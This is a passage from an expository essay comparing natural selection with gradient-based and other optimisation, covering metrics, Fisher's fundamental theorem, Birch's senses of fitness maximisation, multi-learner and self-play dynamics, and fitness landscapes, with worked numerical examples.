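where U is performance and η the learning rate. Frank shows that for small steps this is the gradient multiplied by the inverse of φ's matrix of second derivatives, so choosing φ amounts to choosing a metric. If φ is half the sum of the squared parameters, the method is ordinary gradient ascent. If the parameters are frequencies and φ is Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, the second derivatives are 1/pᵢ, which again gives the Shahshahani metric. The step then multiplies each frequency by e^(ηfᵢ) and rescales the results to sum to one. With η = 1 the frequencies 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.886, 0.098 and 0.016, exactly what the replicator equation gives after one unit of time.

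### Multiplicative weights, sex and weak selection

The multiplicative weights update is a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose scores may change. It gives option i a weight pᵢ and, after seeing the scores ℓᵢ, sets

pᵢ_new = pᵢ(1 + ηℓᵢ) / Σ pⱼ(1 + ηℓⱼ).

This is selection in discrete generations if type i has fitness 1 + ηℓᵢ. When η is small, the types have nearly equal fitness, so selection is weak. *Making the most of potential* shows that if η grows without limit, the rule becomes selection with the scores themselves as fitnesses.

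*Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) extends the correspondence to sexual populations. It shows that under weak selection, the standard equations of population genetics are those of a repeated game in which each locus is a player using multiplicative weights. The alleles at a locus are the player's options, and their frequencies are the weights. An allele's score is its average effect on fitness across the genotypes in which it occurs.

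The result depends on weak selection and, as Barton, Novak and Paixão point out in *Diverse forms of selection in evolution and computer science*, on free recombination. Sex then reshuffles alleles faster than selection can build up combinations, so the allele frequencies at each locus are nearly enough to describe the population. Suppose an allele raises fitness by 0.02 alongside allele B at another locus and lowers it by 0.01 otherwise. If B's frequency is one half, the average effect is +0.005 and the allele spreads. If B's frequency is one fifth, the average effect is −0.004 and the allele declines, even though it still raises fitness by 0.02 alongside B.

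Sex doesn't necessarily make evolution an efficient optimiser, even though Barton and colleagues call multiplicative weights an efficient optimisation algorithm. The algorithm's usual guarantee is that a player's average score will eventually be almost as good as that of the best single option, given what the other players did. A population could satisfy this at every locus and never find the best genotype. *Game changing mutation* also points out that Chastain and colleagues proved neither that the process converges nor that fitness always rises.

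### Selection as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the results to sum to one. Frank notes that this is the equation for selection in discrete generations, with likelihood in place of fitness.

Suppose there is a prior probability of 0.9 that a coin is fair, 0.09 that it lands heads 55 per cent of the time, and 0.01 that it lands heads 75 per cent of the time. After one head, the likelihoods are in the ratio 1.0 to 1.1 to 1.5, like the fitnesses of A, B and C. The probabilities become 0.888, 0.098 and 0.015, and one discrete generation of selection would give the same figures.

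If the next toss is a tail, the likelihoods are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.25. Each hypothesis's likelihood averages 0.5 over the two tosses, but the products are 0.25, 0.2475 and 0.1875, so the fair coin is best supported. Brandon's steady organisms outgrow his alternating ones for the same reason. Selection without mutation cannot bring back a type at zero frequency, just as no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis with a prior of zero.

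### Heritable variation as a metric

For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the Fisher metric on the mean is the inverse of the covariance matrix. *Information-Geometric Optimization with Natural Selection* (Otwinowski, LaMont and Nourmohammad, 2020) uses this to go from a description of changing frequencies to one of changing traits. If traits are normally distributed and offspring resemble their parents exactly, the replicator equation moves the mean at a rate equal to the covariance matrix times the gradient of mean fitness. Lande's equation has the same form, with the genetic covariance matrix G as the inverse metric. Machine learning researchers call a matrix that rescales the gradient like this a preconditioner, and *Direct From Darwin* uses the word for a population's variance.

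A population changes more per generation in directions where it has plenty of heritable variation. Suppose two traits each have a heritable variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9. If selection favours an increase in both, with a slope of 0.1 for each, each mean rises by 0.19 per generation. If it favours an increase in one and a decrease in the other, with slopes of 0.1 and −0.1, the means change by only 0.01 and −0.01. Selection is equally strong in both cases, but the response is 19 times larger in the first. If the covariance were exactly 1, the means would not respond at all to selection in opposite directions, however much the change would increase fitness.

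Optimisers impose similar limits on training. Adam's rescaling can keep a parameter changing slowly even if the current slope is steep. Freezing a parameter during fine-tuning stops it from changing at all, just as a trait with no heritable variation can't respond to selection.

Mutation can restore a population's missing variation, whereas a frozen parameter stays fixed until the programmer unfreezes it. In an earlier version of the 2020 paper, Otwinowski and LaMont (2019) consider a population so uniform that it has only one type, with each new mutation either spreading to everyone or disappearing. They find that the covariance matrix of the mutations then becomes the inverse metric. So a population may still evolve over a longer period in a direction where it has no variation today, and it is permanently unable to do so only if no mutation produces variation in that direction.

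Otwinowski and colleagues also connect selection with Newton's method. If log fitness is quadratic and the traits start out with covariance matrix Σ₀, then after t generations without mutation the mean has moved by

(Σ₀⁻¹/t + C)⁻¹∇f,

where ∇f is the slope of log fitness at the starting mean and C is the curvature, with its sign reversed so that it is positive at a peak. As t grows, Σ₀⁻¹/t shrinks and the total movement approaches a Newton step. With log fitness −½x² − 2y² and variances of 0.1, ten generations take the mean from (4, 2) to (2, 0.4), while Newton's method would reach (0, 0). A real population will usually stop short, because without new variants the mean cannot go beyond the types that already exist.

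Their algorithm based on this result weights candidates by e^(tf), adjusts t to keep the population's diversity at a chosen level, and produces new candidates by recombining the whole population. It follows the natural gradient without storing a covariance matrix. On 24 test functions with five parameters each, it performed about as well as CMA-ES when the diversity level was well chosen, but it needed more careful tuning. It did better on some functions with many peaks and failed completely on one function because of a check for numerical error. The tests support the idea that weighting and recombination can replace explicit matrix calculations in small problems, but they provide little evidence about networks with millions of parameters.

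### Choosing a metric

The choice of metric depends on whether the aim is to describe a process or to design one. A metric used for description has to come from the process itself. For competing asexual types, it follows from how they reproduce. For inherited traits, biologists estimate the genetic covariance matrix, G, from the resemblance between relatives. For a training program, we can get the metric from the update rule.

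A designer can choose how to measure distance, but has to weigh the quality of the steps against the computation they require. A full Fisher matrix for a million parameters has a trillion entries, so practical methods approximate it. Fisher information also has to be calculated from a set of probabilities. A classifier outputs probabilities that can be used, but for a single set of parameters with no probabilities attached, Frank says that calculating the matrix requires "an arbitrary assumption" about how to weight the alternatives. He adds that a local estimate of curvature sometimes gives a better step.

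Changing the units is a good test of a description. Suppose relative fitness rises by 2 for each metre of height, or 0.02 for each centimetre, and the heritable variance is 0.01 square metres, or 100 square centimetres. Lande's equation multiplies the fitness slope by the variance, so it predicts the same increase in both units, 0.02 metres or 2 centimetres. A rule that multiplies the slope by a fixed 0.1 predicts 0.2 metres when height is measured in metres and 0.002 centimetres when it is measured in centimetres. The animals' actual change in height doesn't depend on the units, so at least one of these two predictions must be wrong.

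Frequencies have no units, but we can make a similar check by relabelling types. If a biologist splits type B into two equally common halves with identical fitness, the replicator equation still gives them a combined rate of +0.00774. Under the projected ordinary gradient, the combined rate changes from −0.1 to −0.15, because the plain average now includes 1.1 twice. Passing such tests doesn't show that a metric is right, since a badly estimated G also passes the units test.

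Gradient descent fails the test of units, but it still correctly describes what the program does. Rewriting the model in terms of log-odds changes the steps the program takes. The coordinates are therefore part of the process, and an accurate description has to include them.

### What a metric can and cannot change

A matrix M is positive definite if fᵀMf is positive for every nonzero vector f. If f is the gradient of a fixed objective, then wherever f is nonzero, Mf is also nonzero and a small enough step along it improves the objective. Movement therefore stops at the same stationary points under every positive definite metric, apart from any stopping points created by limits on the variables.

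The metric is not always positive definite. If G has no variation in some direction, a population may stop partway up a slope in that direction. Newton's matrix has a negative entry where the surface curves the wrong way. On the function ½x² − 2y² from the first section, Newton's method therefore jumps straight to the saddle point, whereas steps under a positive definite metric would normally lead away from it.

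Even when the condition holds, the metric affects the path and can determine which peak the process reaches. Suppose performance is xy and both traits must lie between −1 and 1. The peaks at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equally high, with a saddle point between them. The slope is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so if a population starts at (0.4, −0.3), x begins to fall and y begins to rise. If the two traits have equal and constant heritable variances, y becomes positive while x is still above zero, and the population climbs to (1, 1). If x has four times the variance of y, x falls below zero first and the population reaches (−1, −1).

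Even without separate peaks, the choice of distance measure affects the endpoint if the best results form a line. The first section's example has the loss ½(a + b − 2)² and starts at (0, 0). Making the learning rate for a three times that for b moves the endpoint from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5), which is a simple case of implicit bias.

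## Testing whether any quantity is being maximised

For the steepest-ascent results in the previous section, we assumed that the objective stays fixed while the process runs. But selection often changes the fitnesses that drive it, and one learner's progress can change what another learner should do. So before saying that a process maximises something, we have to check that there is a fixed quantity for it to maximise.

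The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that depends only on the current state and never decreases along the path. (For a loss, it never increases.) The claim that a process maximises the quantity requires two separate checks:

1. The quantity rises whenever the state changes.
2. The stable resting points, those to which the process returns after a small disturbance, are maxima of the quantity.

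A process can pass either check and fail the other, as the first section noted for fitness. For example, gradient descent with momentum often ends at a minimum of the loss but overshoots on the way, so the loss sometimes rises. A ball rolling in a bowl similarly rises and falls, but friction steadily reduces its total energy, so total energy is a Lyapunov function if the state includes speed as well as position.

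Finding a cycle is the quickest way to get a negative answer. If a process leaves a state and later returns to it, no function of the state can have risen at every step, because its value must be the same at the end as at the start. This rules out every candidate, including ones nobody has thought of. A positive answer can be much less informative. If a process has one variable and always heads for the same resting point, closeness to that point passes both checks, so we also need an independent reason to care about the quantity.

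### The one-locus theorem

The sickle-cell model from the first section, with fitnesses of 0.9, 1 and 0.2 for people with no, one and two sickle-cell alleles, passes both checks. If p is the frequency of the ordinary allele, mean fitness is

w̄ = 0.2 + 1.6p − 0.9p².

Bourrat (2020), in *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection*, derives the change in one generation, which biologists call Wright's formula:

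Δp = [p(1 − p) / 2w̄] × dw̄/dp.

The factor in brackets is positive when both alleles are present, so the frequency moves in the direction that increases mean fitness. The slope is 1.6 − 1.8p, which is zero at p = 0.889. This is the resting point from the first section, and mean fitness there is 0.911.

A generation is a finite step, however, and a finite step uphill can overshoot. Since mean fitness is quadratic in p, the exact change is

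Δw̄ = (Δp)² × [2w̄ / (p(1 − p)) + D],

where D is the sum of the two homozygotes' fitnesses minus twice the heterozygote's fitness, h. Heterozygotes make up 2p(1 − p) of newborns, so w̄ is at least 2p(1 − p)h, and the first term in the brackets is at least 4h. D is at least −2h. The sum can't be negative, so mean fitness never falls.

The population also stops changing if either allele is missing, but those resting points are unstable, because a few copies of the missing allele would spread. The only stable resting point is therefore the maximum of mean fitness, even though most people at that point are not heterozygotes.

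The theorem assumes a single locus, random mating, constant genotype fitnesses, selection through survival only, and fair inheritance, meaning that each of a parent's two alleles has an equal chance of reaching a given offspring. Bourrat notes that it also holds for more than two alleles. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, warns that the result does not hold in general if any of the model's assumptions fails.

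### Two loci

P. A. P. Moran published a two-locus counterexample in 1964. According to Birch, mean fitness falls over time in Moran's model, and the population comes to rest far from any peak. This happens because offspring inherit new combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent may harm its offspring.

A small example shows how both checks can fail. Suppose that fitness is 0.6 if neither of two loci is heterozygous, 0.7 if one is and 1 if both are. The loci are on different chromosomes, so they recombine freely. At first, the population's eggs and sperm carry only two combinations of alleles, AB and ab, in equal numbers. Half of the newborns are heterozygous at both loci and half at neither, which gives a mean fitness of 0.8.

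The double heterozygotes also produce eggs and sperm with the combinations Ab and aB, so many of the next generation are heterozygous at just one locus, with fitness not much above the minimum. Mean fitness drops to 0.757, then to 0.751, and settles at 0.75. This equilibrium is stable, because selection favours whichever allele becomes rarer and recombination breaks up any association between the loci. But it is a saddle point of mean fitness, which would rise if AB and ab became more common again.

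The allele frequencies stay at one half throughout, so selection never favours one allele over another. The entire fall comes from recombination, which matters in the dispute over Fisher's theorem.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Selection itself can lower mean fitness if fitness is frequency-dependent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose payoffs are numbers of offspring, offspring copy their parents, and pairs meet at random.

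If a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators average 3x offspring and defectors average 1 + 4x. Defectors always average 1 + x more than cooperators, so they spread. The mean number of offspring across the population is 1 + 3x − x², which falls as cooperators become rarer. Starting from 90 per cent cooperators, one generation of selection reduces their share to 84 per cent and the mean from 2.89 to 2.82. In a population that starts with almost all cooperators, the mean eventually falls from nearly 3 to 1.

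The share of defectors passes both checks, since it rises in every generation and is at its maximum when the population comes to rest. It is therefore being maximised, but it only describes which type wins. Sarkar (2014), in *Formal Darwinism*, considers it implausible that frequency-dependent selection maximises even a quantity closely related to fitness. The prisoner's dilemma is consistent with this view, because selection there does not maximise mean fitness even though the population changes in a simple direction. Some other games lack even a simple direction of change.

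In rock-paper-scissors, each type beats one rival and loses to the other. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the replicator equation keeps the product of the three frequencies constant. A population that starts with all three types present but in unequal shares therefore circles around the point of equal shares forever. This rules out any Lyapunov function that rises whenever the population moves, because the function would have to return to its starting value after each cycle.

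### Resting at a fitness minimum

Frequency dependence can also bring a population to a point where its members are less fit than all nearby types. Researchers study this with adaptive dynamics, a method that tests whether a rare mutant can spread in a population whose members share one trait value.

Suppose the residents have trait value x and a rare mutant has value y, and the mutant's growth rate is

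s(y, x) = x² − y² + 2(y − x)².

The first two terms favour values near zero, where food is plentiful. The last term favours being different from the residents, because similar individuals compete for the same food. If the residents are at 1, a mutant at 0.9 grows at a rate of 0.21, while a mutant at 1.1 declines at a rate of 0.19. A series of small mutations therefore moves the residents' value to zero, whichever side it starts on.

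When the residents are at zero, a mutant at y has a growth rate of y², which is positive on both sides of zero. The residents' own growth rate is zero, so they are at a minimum, and any nearby mutant can invade. A mutant at 0.1 does not replace them, because individuals at zero would also grow in number if they were rare. The two types coexist, and further mutations drive their descendants apart, a process called evolutionary branching. Birch points out that a branching point is stable in that populations approach it, but unstable in that mutants can invade it.

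If the 2 in the formula were 0.5, zero would be a fitness maximum. The slope of the mutant's growth rate at the resident's value would still be −2x, so the population would still approach zero. Watching the population approach zero would therefore not be enough to show whether it was heading for a fitness maximum.

### Selfish genetic elements

A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that is inherited by more than the usual share of offspring. Suppose an element is present in 90 per cent of a heterozygote's eggs or sperm instead of half. Fitness is 1 without it, 0.8 with one copy and 0.6 with two. While the element is rare, its frequency grows by a factor of about 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 per generation, although each carrier leaves 20 per cent fewer offspring than a non-carrier.

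If the element's frequency is x, mean fitness is 1 − 0.4x, which falls as the element spreads and ends at 0.6. In the Price equation, when the element is at 50 per cent, selection lowers its frequency by 0.0625 and biased transmission raises it by 0.2. Genotype fitnesses are constant, mating is random and there is one locus, so the only assumption of the one-locus theorem that fails here is fair inheritance.

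### Fisher's fundamental theorem

These falls in mean fitness seem to contradict Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Fisher stated in 1930 that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Variance is never negative, so population geneticists took the theorem to mean that mean fitness never decreases. Read this way, the theorem is true only in special cases.

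Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, argues that this reading came largely from Sewall Wright, who used the theorem to describe how fast populations climb his adaptive landscape. Fisher himself wrote that a quantity that never falls "is not a general property of natural populations".

In 1972 George Price proposed that the theorem is about only part of the change in mean fitness, and Warren Ewens gave a full proof along these lines in 1989. The calculation begins by fitting a straight line that predicts fitness from the number of copies of an allele. The slope is the effect of exchanging one allele for the other, and the variance of the line's predictions is the additive genetic variance. The next step is to change the allele frequencies to those of the next generation while keeping the line fixed. With discrete generations, the resulting change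 in predicted mean fitness is

partial change = additive genetic variance / mean fitness.

In the sickle-cell model at p = 0.5, exchanging a sickle-cell allele for an ordinary one raises predicted fitness by 0.35. Dividing the additive variance, 0.061, by the mean fitness, 0.775, gives a partial change of 0.079. Mean fitness actually rises by only 0.068, because the ordinary allele's advantage shrinks as the allele becomes more common.

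For the two-locus example, the additive variance and the partial change are both zero, though mean fitness falls by 0.043 in the first generation. For the prisoner's dilemma at 90 per cent cooperators, the partial change is +0.112, which is how much the spread of defectors would raise mean fitness if everyone's payoffs stayed the same. But having fewer cooperators reduces everyone's payoffs, which lowers mean fitness by 0.187. The theorem is correct in all three cases, even though mean fitness falls in two of them.

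### Whether the partial change measures selection

Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, argues that the partial change is exactly the part of the change in mean fitness that natural selection causes. One of his examples has genotype fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 and starting frequencies of 20, 40 and 40 per cent. In one generation, mean fitness rises by 0.0074 if organisms mate at random and by 0.0220 if they self-fertilise, but the partial change is 0.0114 in both cases.

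He then supposes that the same three numbers are heights and that every genotype has equal fitness. Mean height still changes, by −0.004 under random mating and +0.010 under self-fertilisation, because mating rearranges the alleles into different genotypes. Selection can't have caused these changes, so a similar rearrangement of fitness values shouldn't count as selection either. Grafen also leaves out later changes in the fitness of each genotype, arguing that natural selection has no foresight.

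Birch denies that this partial change is the whole change due to selection. Selection changes gene frequencies, which often changes the average effects of the alleles, and the partial change omits those consequences. The philosopher Samir Okasha had suggested calling it the change due to selection in a constant environment, where the environment includes the frequencies of other genes. Birch replies that selection cannot act without changing those frequencies, so if they affect fitness, the environment cannot stay constant.

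Grafen's height example is a strong argument for not counting the effects of mating and recombination, including the entire fall in the two-locus example, as effects of selection. The argument is weaker for the prisoner's dilemma, where payoffs drop because selection has made defectors more common. We can count that drop as an effect of selection or count only the immediate effect, and Grafen gives a clear reason for counting only the immediate effect. Mean fitness is not a Lyapunov function under either choice, and Grafen calls fitness "wholly unsuitable" for this mathematical purpose. The theorem uses a new set of average effects in each generation, so its positive changes do not add up to a rise in one fixed quantity.

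### Birch's four senses of maximisation

When evolutionary ecologists speak of maximising fitness, they usually have individual organisms in mind. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, says that examples of falling mean fitness are therefore irrelevant to what they mean. An animal's phenotype can vary and has some best value for that animal, whereas genotype frequencies are a property of the population.

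Birch combines his two distinctions, between means and individuals and between resting points and the direction of change, into four claims. The two models give opposite results:

| Birch's label | Claim | Sickle-cell model | Prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAX-A | Populations are at stable rest exactly where mean fitness is highest | True | False |
| MAX-B | Selection reliably raises mean fitness | True | False |
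| MAX-C | Populations are at stable rest exactly where every individual has its best available phenotype | False | True |
| MAX-D | Selection reliably moves the population towards that point | False | True |

In the prisoner's dilemma, "best" means best given what the others do. When everyone defects, a player who switched to cooperation would get 0 instead of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, add that the mean can also be at its highest when some individuals could do better in another equilibrium, so neither kind of maximisation implies the other.

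### Inclusive fitness

If organisms affect their relatives' reproduction, an individual's own number of offspring is the wrong quantity even for the individual claims. Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, explains that the Price equation records each individual's number of offspring but not whose behaviour was responsible. A gene for helping siblings can spread although helpers have fewer offspring of their own, because the siblings they help often carry the same gene.

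Inclusive fitness, which W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964, assigns these effects to the individual who causes them. It adds a behaviour's effect on the individual's own reproduction to its effects on relatives' reproduction, each multiplied by the relative's relatedness to the individual. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half. If helping a full sibling means the helper has one fewer offspring and the sibling has three more, the change in inclusive fitness is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5, so selection favours helping.

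Relatedness can reverse the result of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that, because of common ancestry, each player meets its own type half the time and a random member of the population the other half. If x is the share of cooperators, cooperators then average 1.5 + 1.5x and defectors average 1 + 2x. Cooperators do better whenever any defectors remain, and selection raises mean fitness from 1 to 3. The payoffs are the same as before, so whether mean fitness rises depends on how players are paired.

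### Grafen's links between selection and optimisation

Grafen (2002) tries to prove a connection between gene frequencies and individual optimisation. He describes optimisation as choosing, from a set of available phenotypes, the one with the highest expected relative fitness. Two conditions connect this to the Price equation. "No scope for selection" means that no gene, real or hypothetical, is expected to change in frequency. "No potential for positive selection" means that no available phenotype would spread if introduced.

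Grafen proves that all individuals have the best phenotype exactly when both conditions hold. If individuals differ in fitness, each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with relative fitness. If they are all equally far below the best, no gene frequency is expected to change, but a better phenotype would spread if it appeared. The proofs assume fair inheritance and exclude mutation, frequency dependence and social behaviour. In 2006 Grafen extended them to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the quantity individuals maximise.

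Birch shows that Grafen's conditions are not the conditions for a stable resting point. If everyone in the sickle-cell model is a heterozygote, they all have the best phenotype, so there is neither scope nor potential for selection. But half of their children are homozygotes, so the population does not stay that way. At the stable resting point, people differ in fitness, so a hypothetical gene that was more common in the fitter people would spread. The population stays there anyway because no such gene is present.

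Okasha and Paternotte object that the links would hold even if genetic constraints were everywhere and prevented good design, so the links can't justify the ecologists' assumption that such constraints are usually unimportant. They see more promise in using the links as axioms for fitness, because one link alone determines the maximised quantity up to an added constant.

Grafen concedes much of this. Birch quotes him as saying in 2008 that the results don't directly state when a population can be expected to reach individual optimality, and in 2014 that the heterozygote cases may "call into question the meaning and value of the links". The remaining dispute is over how exceptional those cases are. Grafen expects something close to fitness maximisation in general, but Birch and Okasha regard that as an empirical claim that the mathematics doesn't support.

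### Temporary constraints

Peter Hammerstein argued in 1996 that genetic obstacles to individual optimality are temporary. He compared a population to a streetcar that makes several stops on its way to a final one. Inheritance determines the temporary stops, but new mutations can get the population moving again, and the final stop is a Nash equilibrium.

In the sickle-cell model, suppose a mutation creates an allele that protects against malaria without causing disease, and gives its carriers a fitness of 1 whatever their other allele is. The population's mean fitness is 0.911, so the new allele initially spreads by almost 10 per cent per generation if it isn't lost by chance while it is still rare. Eventually it gives everyone the best phenotype.

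This argument supports MAX-C better than Grafen's links do, because it explains how a population can escape the constraint. But it also depends on more facts about the organism and its environment, since the required mutation has to be possible and the environment has to stay much the same until that mutation arises and spreads. Birch notes that Grafen can't use the argument for his links, because they assume no mutation. Reaching the final stop doesn't help the population's mean either. In the prisoner's dilemma with random meetings, the final stop is universal defection, which gives a lower mean payoff than universal cooperation.

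In another reply to Birch and Okasha, Bourrat accepts that fitness often depends on frequencies within a local population, but argues that it becomes nearly constant when averaged across very many of them. If all-cooperator groups grow three times as fast as all-defector groups, selection between groups favours cooperation and raises the global mean. This works for traits that last long enough to make whole populations grow or die out. If defectors quickly take over every cooperative group, soon no cooperative groups are left to compare.

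Birch proposes looking for maximisation in particular cases. If an animal's trait is close to the best available, that is evidence that conditions suitable for maximisation existed while the trait evolved, and biologists can then test for those conditions. The counterexamples make a general maximisation theorem unlikely.

### One learner with a fixed loss

Ordinary training passes the test more easily than selection does, since the loss stays the same. Let g be the gradient, η the learning rate and K an upper limit on the size of the curvature. A step of gradient descent then gives

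L(new) ≤ L(old) − η(1 − ηK/2)|g|².

The limit from the first section's example therefore holds more generally, and the loss falls at every step if η is below 2/K and the gradient is not zero. Larger steps can behave differently, as a later section explains. A stable resting point must also be a local minimum, because if a nearby point had a lower loss, a process starting there would never return to the resting point.

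The noise in SGD weakens this guarantee. Suppose the loss is ½x², the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient noise has variance 1. The expected change in the loss in one step is 0.005 − 0.095x², so the loss falls on average when x is more than about 0.23 from the minimum and rises on average when it is closer. Training therefore never settles at the minimum, much as genetic drift keeps a finite population moving around a peak.

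Both results are about the loss on the training data. The error on new data can rise while the training loss falls, so it needs a separate check.

### Two learners

If two learners have different objectives, each can follow its own gradient correctly without either objective improving over time. Suppose one learner controls x and tries to lower the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The slope of xy is y for the first learner and x for the second, so if they move simultaneously,

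x_new = x − ηy and y_new = y + ηx.

Squaring and adding gives

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The distance from (0, 0) grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1, a pair that starts at (1, 0) spirals outwards and is about 1.64 from (0, 0) after 100 steps. The value of xy swings between positive and negative, so neither learner makes lasting progress.

Distance from the centre always rises, so it passes the first check. It fails the second because it has no maximum, and the only resting point is its minimum. Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the pair moves in a circle, so no quantity can rise throughout.

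The order of the updates also matters. If the second learner updates using the first one's new position, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant. For learning rates η below 2, the pair therefore stays on an ellipse.

Another variant makes the learners converge. Each learner calculates where an ordinary step would take the pair, then updates its current position using the slope at that point. This multiplies the squared distance from the centre by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for learning rates η between 0 and 1, so the distance falls at every step and is lowest at the resting point. All three versions have the same objectives, so knowing the learners' objectives is not enough to predict whether they will converge.

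### Reinforcement learning

A single reinforcement learner in a fixed environment has a fixed objective. Its policy, or rule for choosing actions, affects which data it receives, which resembles frequency dependence, but each setting of its parameters still has one expected total reward. Small steps along the exact gradient raise that reward. The same is true if the score for one answer depends on the model's other answers, as in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, because all the answers come from the same parameters. The objective does change if developers replace or retrain the model that supplies the reward.

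The main difficulty is that the training program has to estimate the gradient from the actions the policy takes. If a policy chooses the only rewarded action 1 per cent of the time, a batch of 30 attempts will miss it about 74 per cent of the time. Every reward in the batch is then zero, so the program learns nothing from it, even though making that action more likely would raise the expected reward.

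Average reward can't show whether a model is improving if rewards are compared only within a batch. GRPO, one of the methods that Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared with evolution strategies, takes a group of answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The adjusted rewards always average zero, however good the model becomes. Similarly, mean relative fitness stays at 1 even as a population changes. Progress therefore has to be measured on a fixed scale, such as the accuracy on number puzzles that Qiu and colleagues report.

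The answer can depend on which measure is used. Suppose a model initially has a 30 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After training, it always solves six and never solves the other four. Its average accuracy has doubled to 60 per cent, but the expected share of problems it solves at least once in ten attempts, the pass@k measure in *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), has fallen from about 97 per cent to 60 per cent. Training could have raised one measure at every step while lowering the other, so anyone claiming that it "improves reasoning" has to specify the measure.

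### Self-play

In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself, so its opponent changes whenever it does. Its win rate against the current opponent can therefore be a misleading measure of progress. For example, a system that starts with rock in rock-paper-scissors and always learns the best reply to its previous version will move to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the system doesn't improve overall.

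This is the same difficulty as with Fisher's partial change. Each step is an improvement if the opponents stay as they were, but the opponents then change, so the improvements do not accumulate. Sometimes the skill that beats one opponent also works against the rest, and beating the previous version is then good evidence of progress, but this has to be tested for each game.

One fixed measure is exploitability, the most that an opponent could win on average if it knew the system's strategy. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, while choosing each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0. Exploitability stays at 1 throughout the cycle. It is hard to calculate in large games because it requires finding the best possible opponent. An easier test is to save old versions and play them against the new ones. In the rock-paper-scissors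 example, the fourth version beats the third but loses to the second.

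## Describing the landscape

A process that improves a fixed quantity at every step can still stop far from the best result, because it may reach a point where every available step makes things worse. Whether this happens depends on the landscape, which consists of the fitness of every genotype, or the loss at every parameter setting, and a rule for which of them are neighbours. The chance of getting stuck depends more on how many starting points have an uphill route to a good peak, and how often the process takes one, than on the number of peaks. Peak counts are therefore a poor guide, although researchers usually start with them.

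### Wright's genotypes and Fisher's traits

Wright's landscape has one point for each genotype, and two genotypes are neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other. A peak is a genotype that is fitter than all its neighbours. According to Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, Wright saw that selection could trap a population on a low peak, which it could leave only through genetic drift, a division into smaller populations or a change of environment.

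Fisher's geometric model, published in 1930, has one axis for each trait. Fitness depends only on the distance from a single best combination of traits, so there is one peak. A mutation moves an organism the same distance in the same direction whatever its other genes are.

If an organism has n traits and is at distance d from their optimum, a mutation that moves it a distance r in a random direction helps only when the part of the move that points towards the optimum is more than r²/2d. That part is typically about r/√n in size, so very small mutations help almost half the time, and mutations help less often as r√n/2d grows. With d = 1 and r = 0.2, about 31 per cent of mutations help an organism with 25 traits, but only about 16 per cent help one with 100.

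### Epistasis

Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. The table gives the fitness of the four genotypes that two mutations can produce, with capital letters for the mutated alleles.

| Genotype | No epistasis | Sign epistasis | Reciprocal sign epistasis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ab | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ab | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| aB | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
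| AB | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

With sign epistasis, a mutation is beneficial in one genetic background and harmful in another. If A lowers fitness on its own but raises it once B is present, a population can reach AB only by acquiring B first. With reciprocal sign epistasis, each mutation is harmful alone and beneficial when the other is present, so ab and AB are both peaks, and selection can't take a population from the lower peak to the higher.

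Parks and colleagues note that a landscape can't have several peaks without reciprocal sign epistasis. Suppose that no two genotypes are equally fit and, of all the routes between two peaks, take the one whose lowest point is highest. That lowest point, L, lies between two fitter genotypes, X and Y. If X and Y differed from L at the same position in the DNA, one mutation would turn X into Y and the route could skip L. So X differs from L at one position and Y at another, and a fourth genotype, Z, has both mutations. If Z were fitter than L, the route could go through Z instead and its lowest point would be higher. Z must therefore be less fit than L, so each mutation is beneficial alone and harmful alongside the other, which is reciprocal sign epistasis.

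The reverse does not hold, because a third mutation can open another path. Suppose a mutation C raises the fitness of ab in the last column of the table to 1.02, and that with C present, Ab has fitness 1.05 and AB has 1.08. A population can then gain C, A and B in turn and then lose C, with its fitness rising at every step.

A landscape can also have one peak in Fisher's picture and several in Wright's. Suppose the best value of a trait is 1, the original genotype has the value 0, and two mutations each add 0.8. Either mutation alone brings the trait to 0.8, which is closer to the best value than the original's 0 or the double mutant's 1.6. The two single mutants are therefore separate peaks among the genotypes, although fitness has a single peak as a function of the trait. *On the incongruence of genotype-phenotype and fitness landscapes* finds that multiple peaks among the genotypes become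 almost certain as the number of loci grows, provided that the mutations' effects on the trait add up and selection favours an intermediate value.

### The NK model

Stuart Kauffman's NK model generates landscapes with an adjustable amount of epistasis. A genotype is a string of N sites, each in one of two states, and its fitness is the average of N contributions:

F = (1/N) Σ fᵢ.

Each contribution fᵢ depends on the states of site i and K other sites. The modeller draws its value at random for every combination of those K + 1 states.

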